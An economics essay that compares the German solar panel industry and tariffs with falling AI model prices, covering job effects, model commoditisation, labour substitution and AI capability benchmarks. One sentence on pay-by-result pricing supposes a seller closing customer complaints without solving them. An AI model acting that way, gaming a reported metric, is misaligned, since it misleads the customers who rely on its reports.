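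Chinese companies responded to the tariffs by moving some production abroad, mostly to Southeast Asia. The share of their panels made outside China rose from 5 percent in 2012 to 20 percent in 2019. Gerarden and colleagues built a model of the American panel market that allows for such moves. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to panel prices, inferred each manufacturer's costs from how much it chose to sell, and simulated the market without tariffs. The table shows their estimates of the tariffs' effects between 2014 and 2020. A job-year is one job lasting one year.

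| Affected group | Estimated effect of the tariffs |
|---|---|
| American solar buyers | −$6.9 billion |
| American panel makers | +$1.6 billion |
| Chinese panel makers | −$2.0 billion |
| US government, tariff revenue | +$4.2 billion |
| US government, lower spending on solar subsidies | +$10.1 billion |
| American factory workers | +106,200 job-years, +$6.4 billion in wages |
| American installation workers | −433,800 job-years, −$20.1 billion in wages |

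The US tariffs on solar panels led to the loss of about four installation jobs for every factory job they created. Every solar system in the country needs installers, but American factories supplied less than a quarter of the market, even after 2018. Buyers lost about $65,000 for each additional year of factory work, slightly more than the worker earned in that year.

These job figures are rough. Gerarden and colleagues multiplied the change in gigawatts by the average number of workers per gigawatt and did not subtract people who would have found other work. They also assumed that a 1 percent rise in panel prices cuts panel sales by 1.44 percent, which is a strong response because panels are only part of a system's cost. If panels made up 40 percent of the cost, this assumption would imply an elasticity of 3.6 for complete systems. Using the Connecticut estimate of 0.65 instead would shrink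 the installation losses to roughly 80,000 job-years, slightly less than the factory gain. But about 65 percent of American panels went into large solar parks, whose developers are probably more sensitive to price than homeowners are.

The estimated gain in factory jobs may also be too high. The study's results for a manufacturing subsidy imply around 10 factory workers per megawatt, about three times as many as in German solar manufacturing in 2012. The industry's job count may include people who make other solar equipment. A smaller gain would make the tariffs look worse, so a net loss of jobs still seems the most likely result.

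Whether the tariffs also made the United States poorer overall depends on what one counts. Excluding wages, American financial gains and losses add up to a gain of $9 billion, but only because the government saved $10.1 billion on subsidies for solar systems that nobody built. Gerarden and colleagues estimate the damage from the extra local air pollution at $27.8 billion, which would make the total a loss of $18.8 billion. In a version of the analysis without subsidies or pollution, the tariffs cost the country $2.7 billion, so the case against them does not depend only on the pollution estimate.

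The two American studies measure the share of a tariff that buyers paid in different ways, so their estimates are not directly comparable. Houde and Wang estimate that buyers of complete home systems paid 1.16 dollars for every dollar of tariffs, assuming that manufacturers could not avoid the tariffs. Gerarden and colleagues, who allow for manufacturers moving production, find that a 10 percent increase in the average tariff raised wholesale panel prices by 4.4 percent under the 2014 duties and 6.7 percent after 2018. Both studies find that American manufacturers gained much less than buyers lost.

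### European duties

The European Union had its own duties on Chinese panels from 2013 to September 2018. Chinese manufacturers could avoid them by agreeing to limit their exports and to sell above a minimum price, initially 56 cents per watt. The extra money that buyers paid under this arrangement went to Chinese companies, whereas a duty would at least have raised public revenue.

The duties did not save German solar manufacturing. SolarWorld became insolvent twice while they were in force. The company might have failed sooner without them, but several years of protection did not make it competitive.

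German installations also fell by more than half in 2013, and cuts to the feed-in tariff explain the fall much better than the duties do. Suppose the duties raised panel prices by 20 percent and panels made up 40 percent of a system's cost. A system would then cost 8 percent more, and with an elasticity of 2, installation work would fall by only 14 percent. The duties probably made a bad market somewhat worse for installers.

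### The case for making panels in Europe

Jobs are a weak reason to protect panel makers, but security of supply is a better one. Wirth describes China's position as a critical monopoly and warns that a breakdown in trade would seriously endanger the expansion of solar in Germany. Such a breakdown would also stop much of Europe's remaining panel production, which needs Chinese cells and wafers. A tariff only on finished panels would not reduce this dependence, because European companies could assemble panels from imported cells.

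Relying on imported panels is less dangerous than relying on imported gas. If gas deliveries stop, heating and power plants soon run short, but solar panels already on a roof keep working for close to 30 years. Germany would have time to find other suppliers, but that time would be limited. Wirth expects the country to keep replacing about 15 GW a year even after it has all the solar it needs.

Lost know-how could make those suppliers harder to find. When cell and panel factories closed, German machine builders lost their nearest customers. A country that stops making a product may also lose the engineers who could improve it. Economists make a related argument for protecting young industries, which may become competitive if they have time to learn. Gerarden and colleagues tested whether production in a country gets cheaper as its solar industry grows, and found no clear effect once they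 used earlier output to predict later costs. Their model leaves out learning over time, so it cannot rule out the argument. But the American tariffs led to almost no cell or wafer production, where most of the missing expertise lies.

According to an estimate that Wirth cites, a fully European supply chain would double the cost of a panel, but a large solar park would cost only about 20 percent more, and its electricity 0.75 cents more per kilowatt-hour. A typical household uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and about 17 percent of German electricity is solar. If all of that solar power came from parks with European panels, the household would pay roughly 4.50 euros more a year before tax. Many people might accept that increase to avoid depending on imported panels.

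Installers have more reason to object, because they would lose work so that others could have factory jobs. If solar parks cost 20 percent more, developers would build 11 percent fewer at an elasticity of 0.65 and 31 percent fewer at an elasticity of 2. A country with 50,000 installation workers would then lose between 5,600 and 15,300 of those jobs. Factories large enough to supply all of Germany would provide about 13,000. The price of small roof systems would rise by less than 20 percent, so the real losses should be towards the lower end.

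A production subsidy avoids this conflict because it supports factories without making panels more expensive. Gerarden and colleagues simulated an American subsidy of 7 cents per watt in place of the tariffs. In their simulation, it added 59,400 job-years in factories and 6,100 in installation between 2014 and 2020, and cost the government about half a billion dollars. Spending the same amount to subsidize panels from any country raised American welfare more, because production was cheaper abroad, but it would not reduce dependence on China. Taxpayers pay directly for secure supplies under a domestic subsidy, while solar buyers and installers pay for them under a tariff. The American tariffs did not produce a complete supply chain.

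## Who corresponds to the panel maker and the installer in AI

German panel makers and installers were different companies doing different work, so it is fairly easy to tell which lost when panels became cheap. AI has no such obvious division, and people who compare it with solar assign the roles in two ways.

In the more common version of the analogy, the AI model is the panel, the companies that develop models are the manufacturers, and those that fit models into other businesses are the installers. Al Jazeera's *China's AI is quietly making big inroads in Silicon Valley* (2025) quotes the Beijing analyst Poe Zhao on China's cheap models: "This is the solar panel playbook running on software." In the other version, cognitive work is the panel. The people who now earn a living by drafting contracts or translating manuals are the manufacturers, and whoever applies, checks or acts on the result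 is the installer.

| Role in German solar | If the AI model is the panel | If cognitive work is the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | A model's output | A draft, translation or piece of code |
| Panel maker | Companies that develop models | People who sell such work |
| Installer | Companies that fit models into businesses | People who apply, check or act on the work |
| Cheap rival | Open-weight models | AI in general |

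Both versions could turn out to be right, but different people would lose in each. A price war between AI companies mainly threatens their investors and a fairly small number of employees, while cheap cognitive work threatens millions of people who have never worked for an AI company. A translation agency that builds a cheap model into its service is an installer in the first column, but its translators are panel makers in the second, so they could lose work even if the agency does well.

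### How cheap AI has become

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Token prices have fallen rapidly, according to AI as Normal Technology, but the price of a token is a bit like the price of a solar panel of unknown wattage. The cost of doing the same work to the same standard is a better measure. Quartz (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash found that two newer models performed better than the ones it had been using and cost less. One was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other was from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had also made the models that DoorDash was replacing.

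Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, shows how far the price of older capabilities has fallen. It costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $3 per million it writes, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026). Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses, and the model completed 65.4 percent of them. Two closed models from the previous generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, completed 55.3 percent and 40.8 percent. Amazon chose the tasks itself, though it kept them out of Ergo's training data. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most of the public tests Amazon reports.

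Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task in the test, compared with $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's current Opus 5.5 completed 85.3 percent of the tasks, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Some of the low prices may reflect losses. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concludes that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. Chinese solar panel makers also sold below cost, and buyers had to expect prices to recover eventually.

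An open-weight model is different because its developer cannot take it back. A company that has downloaded one can keep running as many copies as its computers can handle, even if the developer goes bankrupt or raises the price of the next version. Today's capabilities should therefore stay cheap, although future ones may not. The committees report that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

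The committees also found that the United States had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. American companies are giving models away too, so keeping Chinese ones out would not restore the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI could once charge. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models. The second proposal is more like a subsidy for domestic panels than a tariff. It would keep costs low for companies that use AI, but give Anthropic and OpenAI another competitor.

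### Why expensive models still sell

German revenue from solar systems and components fell by three quarters in the three years after 2011. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, grew about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). So far, demand for its models has grown far faster than cheap competitors have taken customers away.

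One reason is that a weak model is harder to compensate for than a weak panel. A homeowner whose panels produce 20 percent less power can usually add another panel, but a company whose AI fails at a task may have to pay a person to do it. By Amazon's figures, Opus 5.5 costs roughly $12.70 more per task than Ergo and succeeds on about 20 more tasks per hundred. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice if each failure costs the company more than about $64, which may be less than the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time.

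The advantage of the closed models also varies a lot with the type of work. These are some of the scores that Amazon reports, where higher is better:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
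| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

On the first two tests, a buyer has little reason to pay extra. But on very long tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 succeeds more than three times as often as the best open model, and German panel makers never had a comparable lead.

But customers can use expensive models for only the tasks that need them. Suppose a company tries Ergo first and gives Opus 5.5 only the 35 percent of tasks that Ergo fails. If the company can recognise failures cheaply, its average cost falls from about $14.10 to $6.30 per task, and Anthropic's revenue from that company falls by about two thirds. Some companies already divide their work in a similar way. DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi, and the information company Thomson Reuters has moved document review from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's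 open-weight Qwen, according to Fortune (2026).

An AI investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to handle 95 percent of business queries eventually. Even if this guess proved right, closed models could still bring in most of the revenue. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If the remaining 5 percent of queries cost 50 times as much each, they would account for 72 percent of all spending. At ten times the price, their share would be 34 percent.

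Usage figures need the same caution. Cheng (2026) reports in *China's cheap AI flood* that Chinese models process more than four times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. But if a Chinese token costs a tenth as much, American models would still bring in about 2.5 times as much revenue there. OpenRouter's customers also probably care more about price than most.

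### The risk of becoming a commodity

Even if closed models stay ahead, competition between them could eliminate their developers' profit. Suppose two companies have each spent $10 billion developing equally good models, and each model costs $1 per million tokens to run. If one company charges $5, the other can charge $4.90 and win its customers. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price approaches $1, where neither can recover its $10 billion. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox.

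AI as Normal Technology argues that AI models come unusually close to meeting the conditions for strong price competition. Several companies have models of similar quality, customers can compare them on public tests, and software makes switching easy. The essay also argues that selling more tokens at thin margins wouldn't be enough to recover the investment in AI. If the industry invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion and has to earn it back in five years at a net margin of 5 percent, it needs revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world economy. Even at a margin of 20 percent, it would need $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year.

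The claim that models are similar fits routine work better than the long tasks in Amazon's tests, on which Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44.9. But a lead is valuable only until competitors catch up, and Ergo already outperforms the last generation of closed models on Amazon's coding test. Model companies therefore have to keep spending on development to stay ahead.

Competitors can also learn from the leading models. The House committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce some of those models' abilities. By contrast, German machine builders were paid for the complete production lines they sold to China.

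Anthropic's sales growth doesn't settle the question either. Much of it came while computing power was scarce, and a silicon shortage in the 2000s let even high-cost panel makers earn good money. Q-Cells then went from a profit to a huge loss within a year. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second, and has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to protect AI companies' margins, but AI as Normal Technology considers the scarcity temporary. The solar precedent favours the view that it is temporary, but doesn't show how long it will last.

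### Model makers that become installers

The most promising way for model companies to avoid the panel makers' fate is to sell something customers cannot easily replace. AI as Normal Technology calls this moving "up the stack", from raw model output to finished products and services. OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT rather than from selling access to its models, and Anthropic sells the coding tool Claude Code. Both also help customers redesign their work around AI, so they correspond to installers as well as panel makers.

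An AI assistant that has stored years of a company's documents, procedures and past conversations is hard to replace, even if another AI company offers an equally good model. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, works more like a colleague than a tool, and could accumulate knowledge that exists nowhere else in the customer's company. Model companies might then charge by result, for example for each customer complaint resolved, instead of by token. But somebody would have to measure the results, and a seller paid per resolved complaint has a reason to close complaints without solving them.

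DoorDash's experience suggests that this kind of lock-in is still limited. It told the House committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Customers that know about the risk can also insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for.

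German panel makers tried something similar. Solarwatt switched to complete energy systems after closing its factory, and soon afterwards it planned to cut more than half of its staff. The AI companies are making the change while their sales are still growing, which should help.

If they succeed, independent installers may gain less than the solar analogy predicts. Some installers have done very well so far. Cursor, a coding tool whose Composer 2 model runs on a base from Moonshot, attracted a $60 billion takeover by SpaceX, according to Slashdot. The legal technology company Harvey built its newest model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. These companies pay less for their main input and can still charge for what they add. But the takeover price reflects the gain to Cursor's owners and is a poor guide to how many people such companies will employ, especially as AI becomes able to do some of the integration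 work.

Many users need no separate installer. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. Chinese panel makers at least received a low price for their panels, whereas with these models the money goes to whoever supplies the computers. Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it earns money when customers run the model in its data centres. As early as March 2025, Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, expected interchangeable models to shift value both to applications and to the underlying hardware. Solar has no close equivalent to the hardware business, because an installed panel needs only sunlight to produce power.

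### When the same person makes and installs

If cognitive work is the panel, the manufacturer and the installer are often the same person. A lawyer might spend 60 hours of a case reviewing documents and 40 advising the client. If AI makes the review free and clients get the full saving, the case costs 60 percent less. Clients then bring more cases, and each still needs 40 hours of advice.

With the Connecticut elasticity of 0.65, demand for advice grows by 81 percent, as installation work does in the solar example when panels are 60 percent of the cost and become free. But the lawyers' total hours fall by 27 percent, because they have lost the review work. A solar installer gains from cheaper panels if customers respond at all, while the lawyers as a group gain hours only if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of 2, their hours would rise to 2.5 times the original total. These figures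 also assume that AI cannot give the advice.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, makes a similar distinction in Social Science Bites' *David Autor on the Labor Market* (2025). AI turns the most expert tasks of translators, illustrators and some programmers into commodities. Doctors, lawyers and building contractors can hand routine paperwork to AI and spend more time on what they do best. Exposure to technology can therefore raise or lower the value of a job. Air traffic controllers work with far more technology than school crossing guards and earn about five times as much, although both prevent collisions.

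More work for installers also doesn't guarantee good pay. Taxi drivers once sold both driving and knowledge of the streets. Autor explains in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal* that ride-hailing apps supplied the routes, which let many more people compete with existing drivers. Knowledge of the streets corresponds to the panel, which became cheap, and driving corresponds to the installation, which almost anyone with a licence could do. German solar installers had better protection because connecting a system takes a qualified electrician.

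### Slok and Autor on the China shock

Economists mostly discuss this version of the analogy through a larger case, the "China shock". After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, cheap imports hurt American manufacturers much as cheap panels later hurt German ones. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues in a post for the firm (2026) that AI is "following the same playbook". Chinese imports destroyed factory jobs, but they also gave American companies cheaper inputs, which helped them grow and hire, and national unemployment stayed low. Slok expects that AI will similarly create more jobs than it destroys.

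Slok applies the installer argument to a whole economy. *'The gains will be substantial'* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds his example that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent over the past decade, although AI can do parts of their work. Cheaper scans could have increased demand, but an ageing population needs more scans anyway. Slok's forecast is an investor's position, and the China shock does not support it as well as the post suggests.

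Low unemployment is a weak test, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Autor, who coined the term "China shock" with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, finds that the affected places have largely recovered, with new jobs in health care, warehousing and retail. But most of the workers who lost factory jobs did not get the new ones, and they were more likely to stay than to move away. If AI repeated the China shock, the country might gain while many displaced workers never recovered.

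Autor does not think AI will repeat the Chinese precedent. Rogelberg contrasts his remarks with Slok's, but they come from a podcast that MIT's *David Autor on AI’s impact on jobs, expertise, and labor markets* (2025) dates to July 2025, ten months before Slok's post. Both men expect AI to displace workers, but they disagree about whether the Chinese precedent is a useful guide to how that will happen and who will be hurt.

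### A rival's price and a company's own savings

Autor's most important distinction is about employers. Suppose an American factory makes a chair for $100 and a Chinese competitor starts selling an equally good one for $50. The factory cannot match that price, so it closes and its workers all lose their jobs. German panel makers were in much the same position.

Suppose an insurance company spends $100 on handling a claim, and AI cuts that to $80. The company earns $20 more on every claim. It may dismiss some of its claims handlers because it needs fewer of them, but the business itself is healthier. In Gardels's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Autor says companies will welcome AI because they can do the same work "with fewer inputs".

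The distinction is clearest when a company is among the first to use AI. Once other insurers have the same technology, competition pushes the price of handling a claim towards $80, and customers get much of the saving. An insurer that has not adopted AI then faces a competitor's lower price, just as the chair factory did. Autor's point also fits some businesses poorly from the start. A translation agency may cut its costs with AI, but its customers can use the same AI without the agency. Autor's claim that AI will not put whole industries out of business seems too confident for companies whose main product is cognitive work.

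Still, most companies buy cognitive work to sell something else, so Autor is probably right about them. This could leave displaced workers with fewer allies. When cheap panels threatened SolarWorld, the company asked for tariffs, and its workers and shareholders both wanted protection. An insurer that profits from replacing its claims handlers has no reason to ask the government to make AI more expensive. Its shareholders correspond to the installers, at least until competition lowers prices.

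### Losses spread across the country

The China shock closed whole industries in particular towns, while Autor expects AI to take over tasks in nearly every industry and region. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the American research group EIG, supports the geographical part of this with data. The ten American areas most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten areas most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. The damage that First Solar's closure did to Frankfurt (Oder) is therefore a poor guide to AI's likely effects.

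EIG concludes that AI should do less damage than the China shock did. The people most exposed to AI have more education and higher pay, and well-paid workers coped better with Chinese imports. Over 16 years, low-paid workers in the most affected industries lost 1.2 years' worth of their original earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

That evidence may not carry over to AI. A well-paid manager who left a furniture factory in 2003 could look for office work in an industry that Chinese imports did not affect. If AI lowers the demand for office work in every industry, the next job may be no safer than the last. AI could also affect more people. EIG counts about 5 percent of American workers as highly exposed to Chinese imports, whereas 27 percent have jobs in which AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of the tasks.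 Perhaps only a small part of that group will lose their jobs, but the 27 percent estimate relies partly on judgments by an early version of GPT-4, and AI can do many more tasks now.

The speed of the change could matter more than its geography. In Autor's example, an occupation in which 5 percent of workers retire each year could disappear over 20 years without dismissals, but if it disappeared in seven years, 65 percent of the workers would lose their jobs. Solar employment in Germany fell by 55 percent in two years, and retirement at Autor's rate would have covered only about 10 percentage points of that. EIG expects the need to build data centres to slow AI down, since replacing millions of workers takes a lot of computing power. It also points out that central banks can respond better to a national loss of demand than to the collapse of one town's economy.

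Widely scattered losses are harder to compensate in other ways. The EU's adjustment fund helps after mass layoffs, but a thousand companies that each employ two fewer clerks may never announce one. Autor notes that the United States has lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone talking about a "clerical shock". He considers wage insurance more effective than the retraining the United States offered after the China shock. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when their next job pays less, wherever they live and whatever industry they worked in. A government would still have to decide whether people must prove that they lost their job because of AI. Proving this would often be impossible, but covering everyone who takes a pay cut after losing a job would cost much more.

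## What happens when AI can do the complementary work

Cheap solar panels created work for German installers because someone had to mount each additional system and connect it to the grid. Cheap AI may not create similar jobs. Using AI to handle customer complaints, for example, involves connecting the model to the company's order records, testing it, correcting its mistakes and dealing with customers who are still unhappy. AI systems can already write the connecting code, run the tests and talk to many of the customers.

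If AI does only part of the complementary work, the people who do the rest are in much the same position as solar installers. But if AI can do nearly all of that work, companies have more reason to replace the people who do it too each time the price of AI falls.

### When AI and workers are substitutes

In the formula for derived demand, a cheaper input creates work only if customers respond to the lower price (η) more strongly than producers replace labor with the input (σ). For solar installation, σ is close to zero. For AI, it could be well above 1, because a company can often buy more AI instead of more labor.

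Suppose AI makes up 60 percent of the cost of a service and human labour the other 40 percent, with σ = 3 and η = 2. If wages stay the same and p is the price of AI relative to its starting level, the cost of the service is

c = [0.6 × p^(1−σ) + 0.4]^(1/(1−σ))

Now the price of AI halves.

1. The cost of the service falls to (0.6 × 4 + 0.4)^(−1/2), or about 0.60.
2. Customers buy c^(−η), or 2.8 times as much.
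3. Producers switch to AI wherever they can, so each unit of the service takes only c^σ, or 0.21 times as much labour as before.
4. Total labour is 2.8 × 0.21, or about 0.60 times its original level.

In the solar example, the same price cut, with the same cost share and η, doubled the demand for labour. The table shows how the result changes with σ.

| σ | Cost of the service | Sales | Labour per unit | Total labour |
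|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (solar) | 0.70 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.30 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

A higher σ raises sales a little, because producers who can switch to the cheap input save more. But it reduces the labour in each unit by far more. At σ = 3, customers would have to buy 4.7 times as much to keep everyone employed, which requires an η of 3. Only the highest estimates for home solar systems were above that. An η that high seems unlikely for many services, such as tax preparation, where few customers would need much more than they already buy.

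Further price cuts make this worse. Solar installers gain less from each successive halving of the panel price, but at σ = 3 each halving removes a larger share of the remaining work. The first removes 40 percent and the fourth nearly 50 percent, which leaves only 8 percent of the original labour.

Treating σ as a fixed number is a simplification, because most jobs consist of many tasks. AI may fully replace a worker in one task and make the worker's other tasks more valuable. As AI learns to do more of those other tasks, σ for the whole job rises. Workers could gain from cheap AI for several years, as solar installers did from cheap panels, and then start to lose from it.

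### How much of the surrounding work AI can do

Freelance work is a good test because clients pay for a finished product. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

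An AI with a success rate of 41 percent replaces less than 41 percent of the work, because somebody has to find the failures. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours, checking AI's attempt takes one hour, and the freelancer redoes every project that fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average project takes 10.75 hours of human work, so using AI wastes time. At 41.3 percent it takes 6.9 hours, and clients would have to order about 46 percent more projects to keep freelancers equally busy. At 90 percent it takes two hours, half of which is checking.

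The index covers only projects that a client can describe to a stranger and receive over the internet. It leaves out most of the work of finding out what a client needs, and all work that must be done in person.

FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, covers more of the work that goes with writing code. It grades changes by whether a software project's maintainers would accept them, so code that works but is hard to maintain can still fail. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The test doesn't measure whether AI can decide which changes are worth making.

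METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year.

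The speed of this growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Tenfold increases also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

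Even if the 27-hour horizon is accurate, AI may not be able to replace an employee for three days. It fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, and METR tests it on self-contained tasks with clear instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows the project might be faster.

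AI also does worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some very large projects already need little human work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. It rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully. A rewrite of this size would once have taken a team, but here the complementary work took one engineer less than two weeks. The job suited AI unusually well because the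 old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and one success is little evidence of how often such projects fail.

### Physical work

How long people keep the remaining work depends on why AI isn't doing it. If AI lacks the ability, a better model may be enough to change that. If the law requires a person or customers prefer one, people could keep the work even when AI could do it better.

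Physical work is protected mostly because AI can't do it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think people will probably keep rewiring renovated buildings and helping dementia patients through the night for at least several decades. Movement feels easy to people but takes a machine a lot of computation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of walking over uneven ground, which is similar to what solar installers do on a roof.

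They nevertheless expect advances in robotics to affect manual jobs much as AI affects office jobs. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations, and its latest models have designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But a robot also has to be cheaper than an electrician before anyone uses it on a roof, so people could keep doing physical work for some time after robots become able to do it.

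AI could affect tradespeople well before that. If it displaces office workers, some will train as electricians, and more competition for the same installation jobs would lower existing electricians' pay. The three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship would only delay this.

### Checking the results

People may still have work checking for mistakes in tasks that AI does itself. But AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train it by rewarding correct results, and these tasks need the fewest human checkers. For example, Anthropic's latest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can verify every step.

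Human checking should last longer where success is hard to define or takes years to become clear. The same probably applies to choosing what work to do. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. People make that decision because AI is not yet good enough at it, and AI could take it over if it improves.

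Checking AI's work could pay very well for a while. a16z quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who speculates that when AI does 99 percent of a job, the person doing the last 1 percent becomes extremely valuable because the rest of the work has to wait for them. Their pay would rise until AI could do that part too, and then collapse. Patel adds that pay would rise this way only if the person is hard to replace, which might be true of a radiologist but probably not of the safety driver in a robotaxi.

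### Legal responsibility

The law can reserve work for people no matter how good AI gets. a16z expects governments to protect jobs by requiring a person to perform or approve safety functions in many industries.

Requiring a person to sign off on work preserves far fewer hours of labour than requiring a person to do the whole task. Suppose a contract used to take a lawyer ten hours, and reviewing AI's draft takes half an hour. One lawyer can then sign 20 times as many contracts, so demand would have to grow twentyfold to keep every lawyer busy. The lawyers who remain might do very well, since clients would still need someone with a licence.

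Such rules also need public support. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges proved clearly less biased and more consistent than human judges, it might become untenable to leave cases to humans. Protecting jobs also means giving up more output as AI improves. In one of their simulations, a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have produced.

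### Local knowledge

An experienced employee may know that a certain customer always pays late, or that the wiring in a building doesn't match the plans. METR's tests leave out this kind of knowledge, so AI's scores on them make people look easier to replace than they are.

AI often lacks local knowledge only because nobody has written it down. A company that gives an AI assistant years of messages and documents removes part of its employees' advantage, and a few photographs could show the assistant a house's wiring. Employees who realise this may have good reason not to share some of what they know.

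Handing work back and forth between people and AI also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that lets AI carry out several neighbouring steps in a row. In the model, giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it can be a mistake. Suppose a person does the middle step of a process in ten minutes, slightly better than AI would. If that person needs another 20 minutes to understand AI's earlier work and explain what it should do next, the company may prefer to let AI do everything. The person's local knowledge protects their job only if it improves the result enough to justify the interruption.

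### Services people want from a person

Some customers will want a person even if AI can do everything the person does. Chess programs have been better than the best players for decades, but people still watch humans play. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society keeps human by choice, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. In their model, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough of these jobs.

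Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best human therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. This is fairly convincing for medical treatment, since few parents would refuse their child a better diagnosis because a computer made it. It is less convincing for services that people value because a human provides them. For example, some believers will still want a human priest even if more computing power can make an AI priest wiser.

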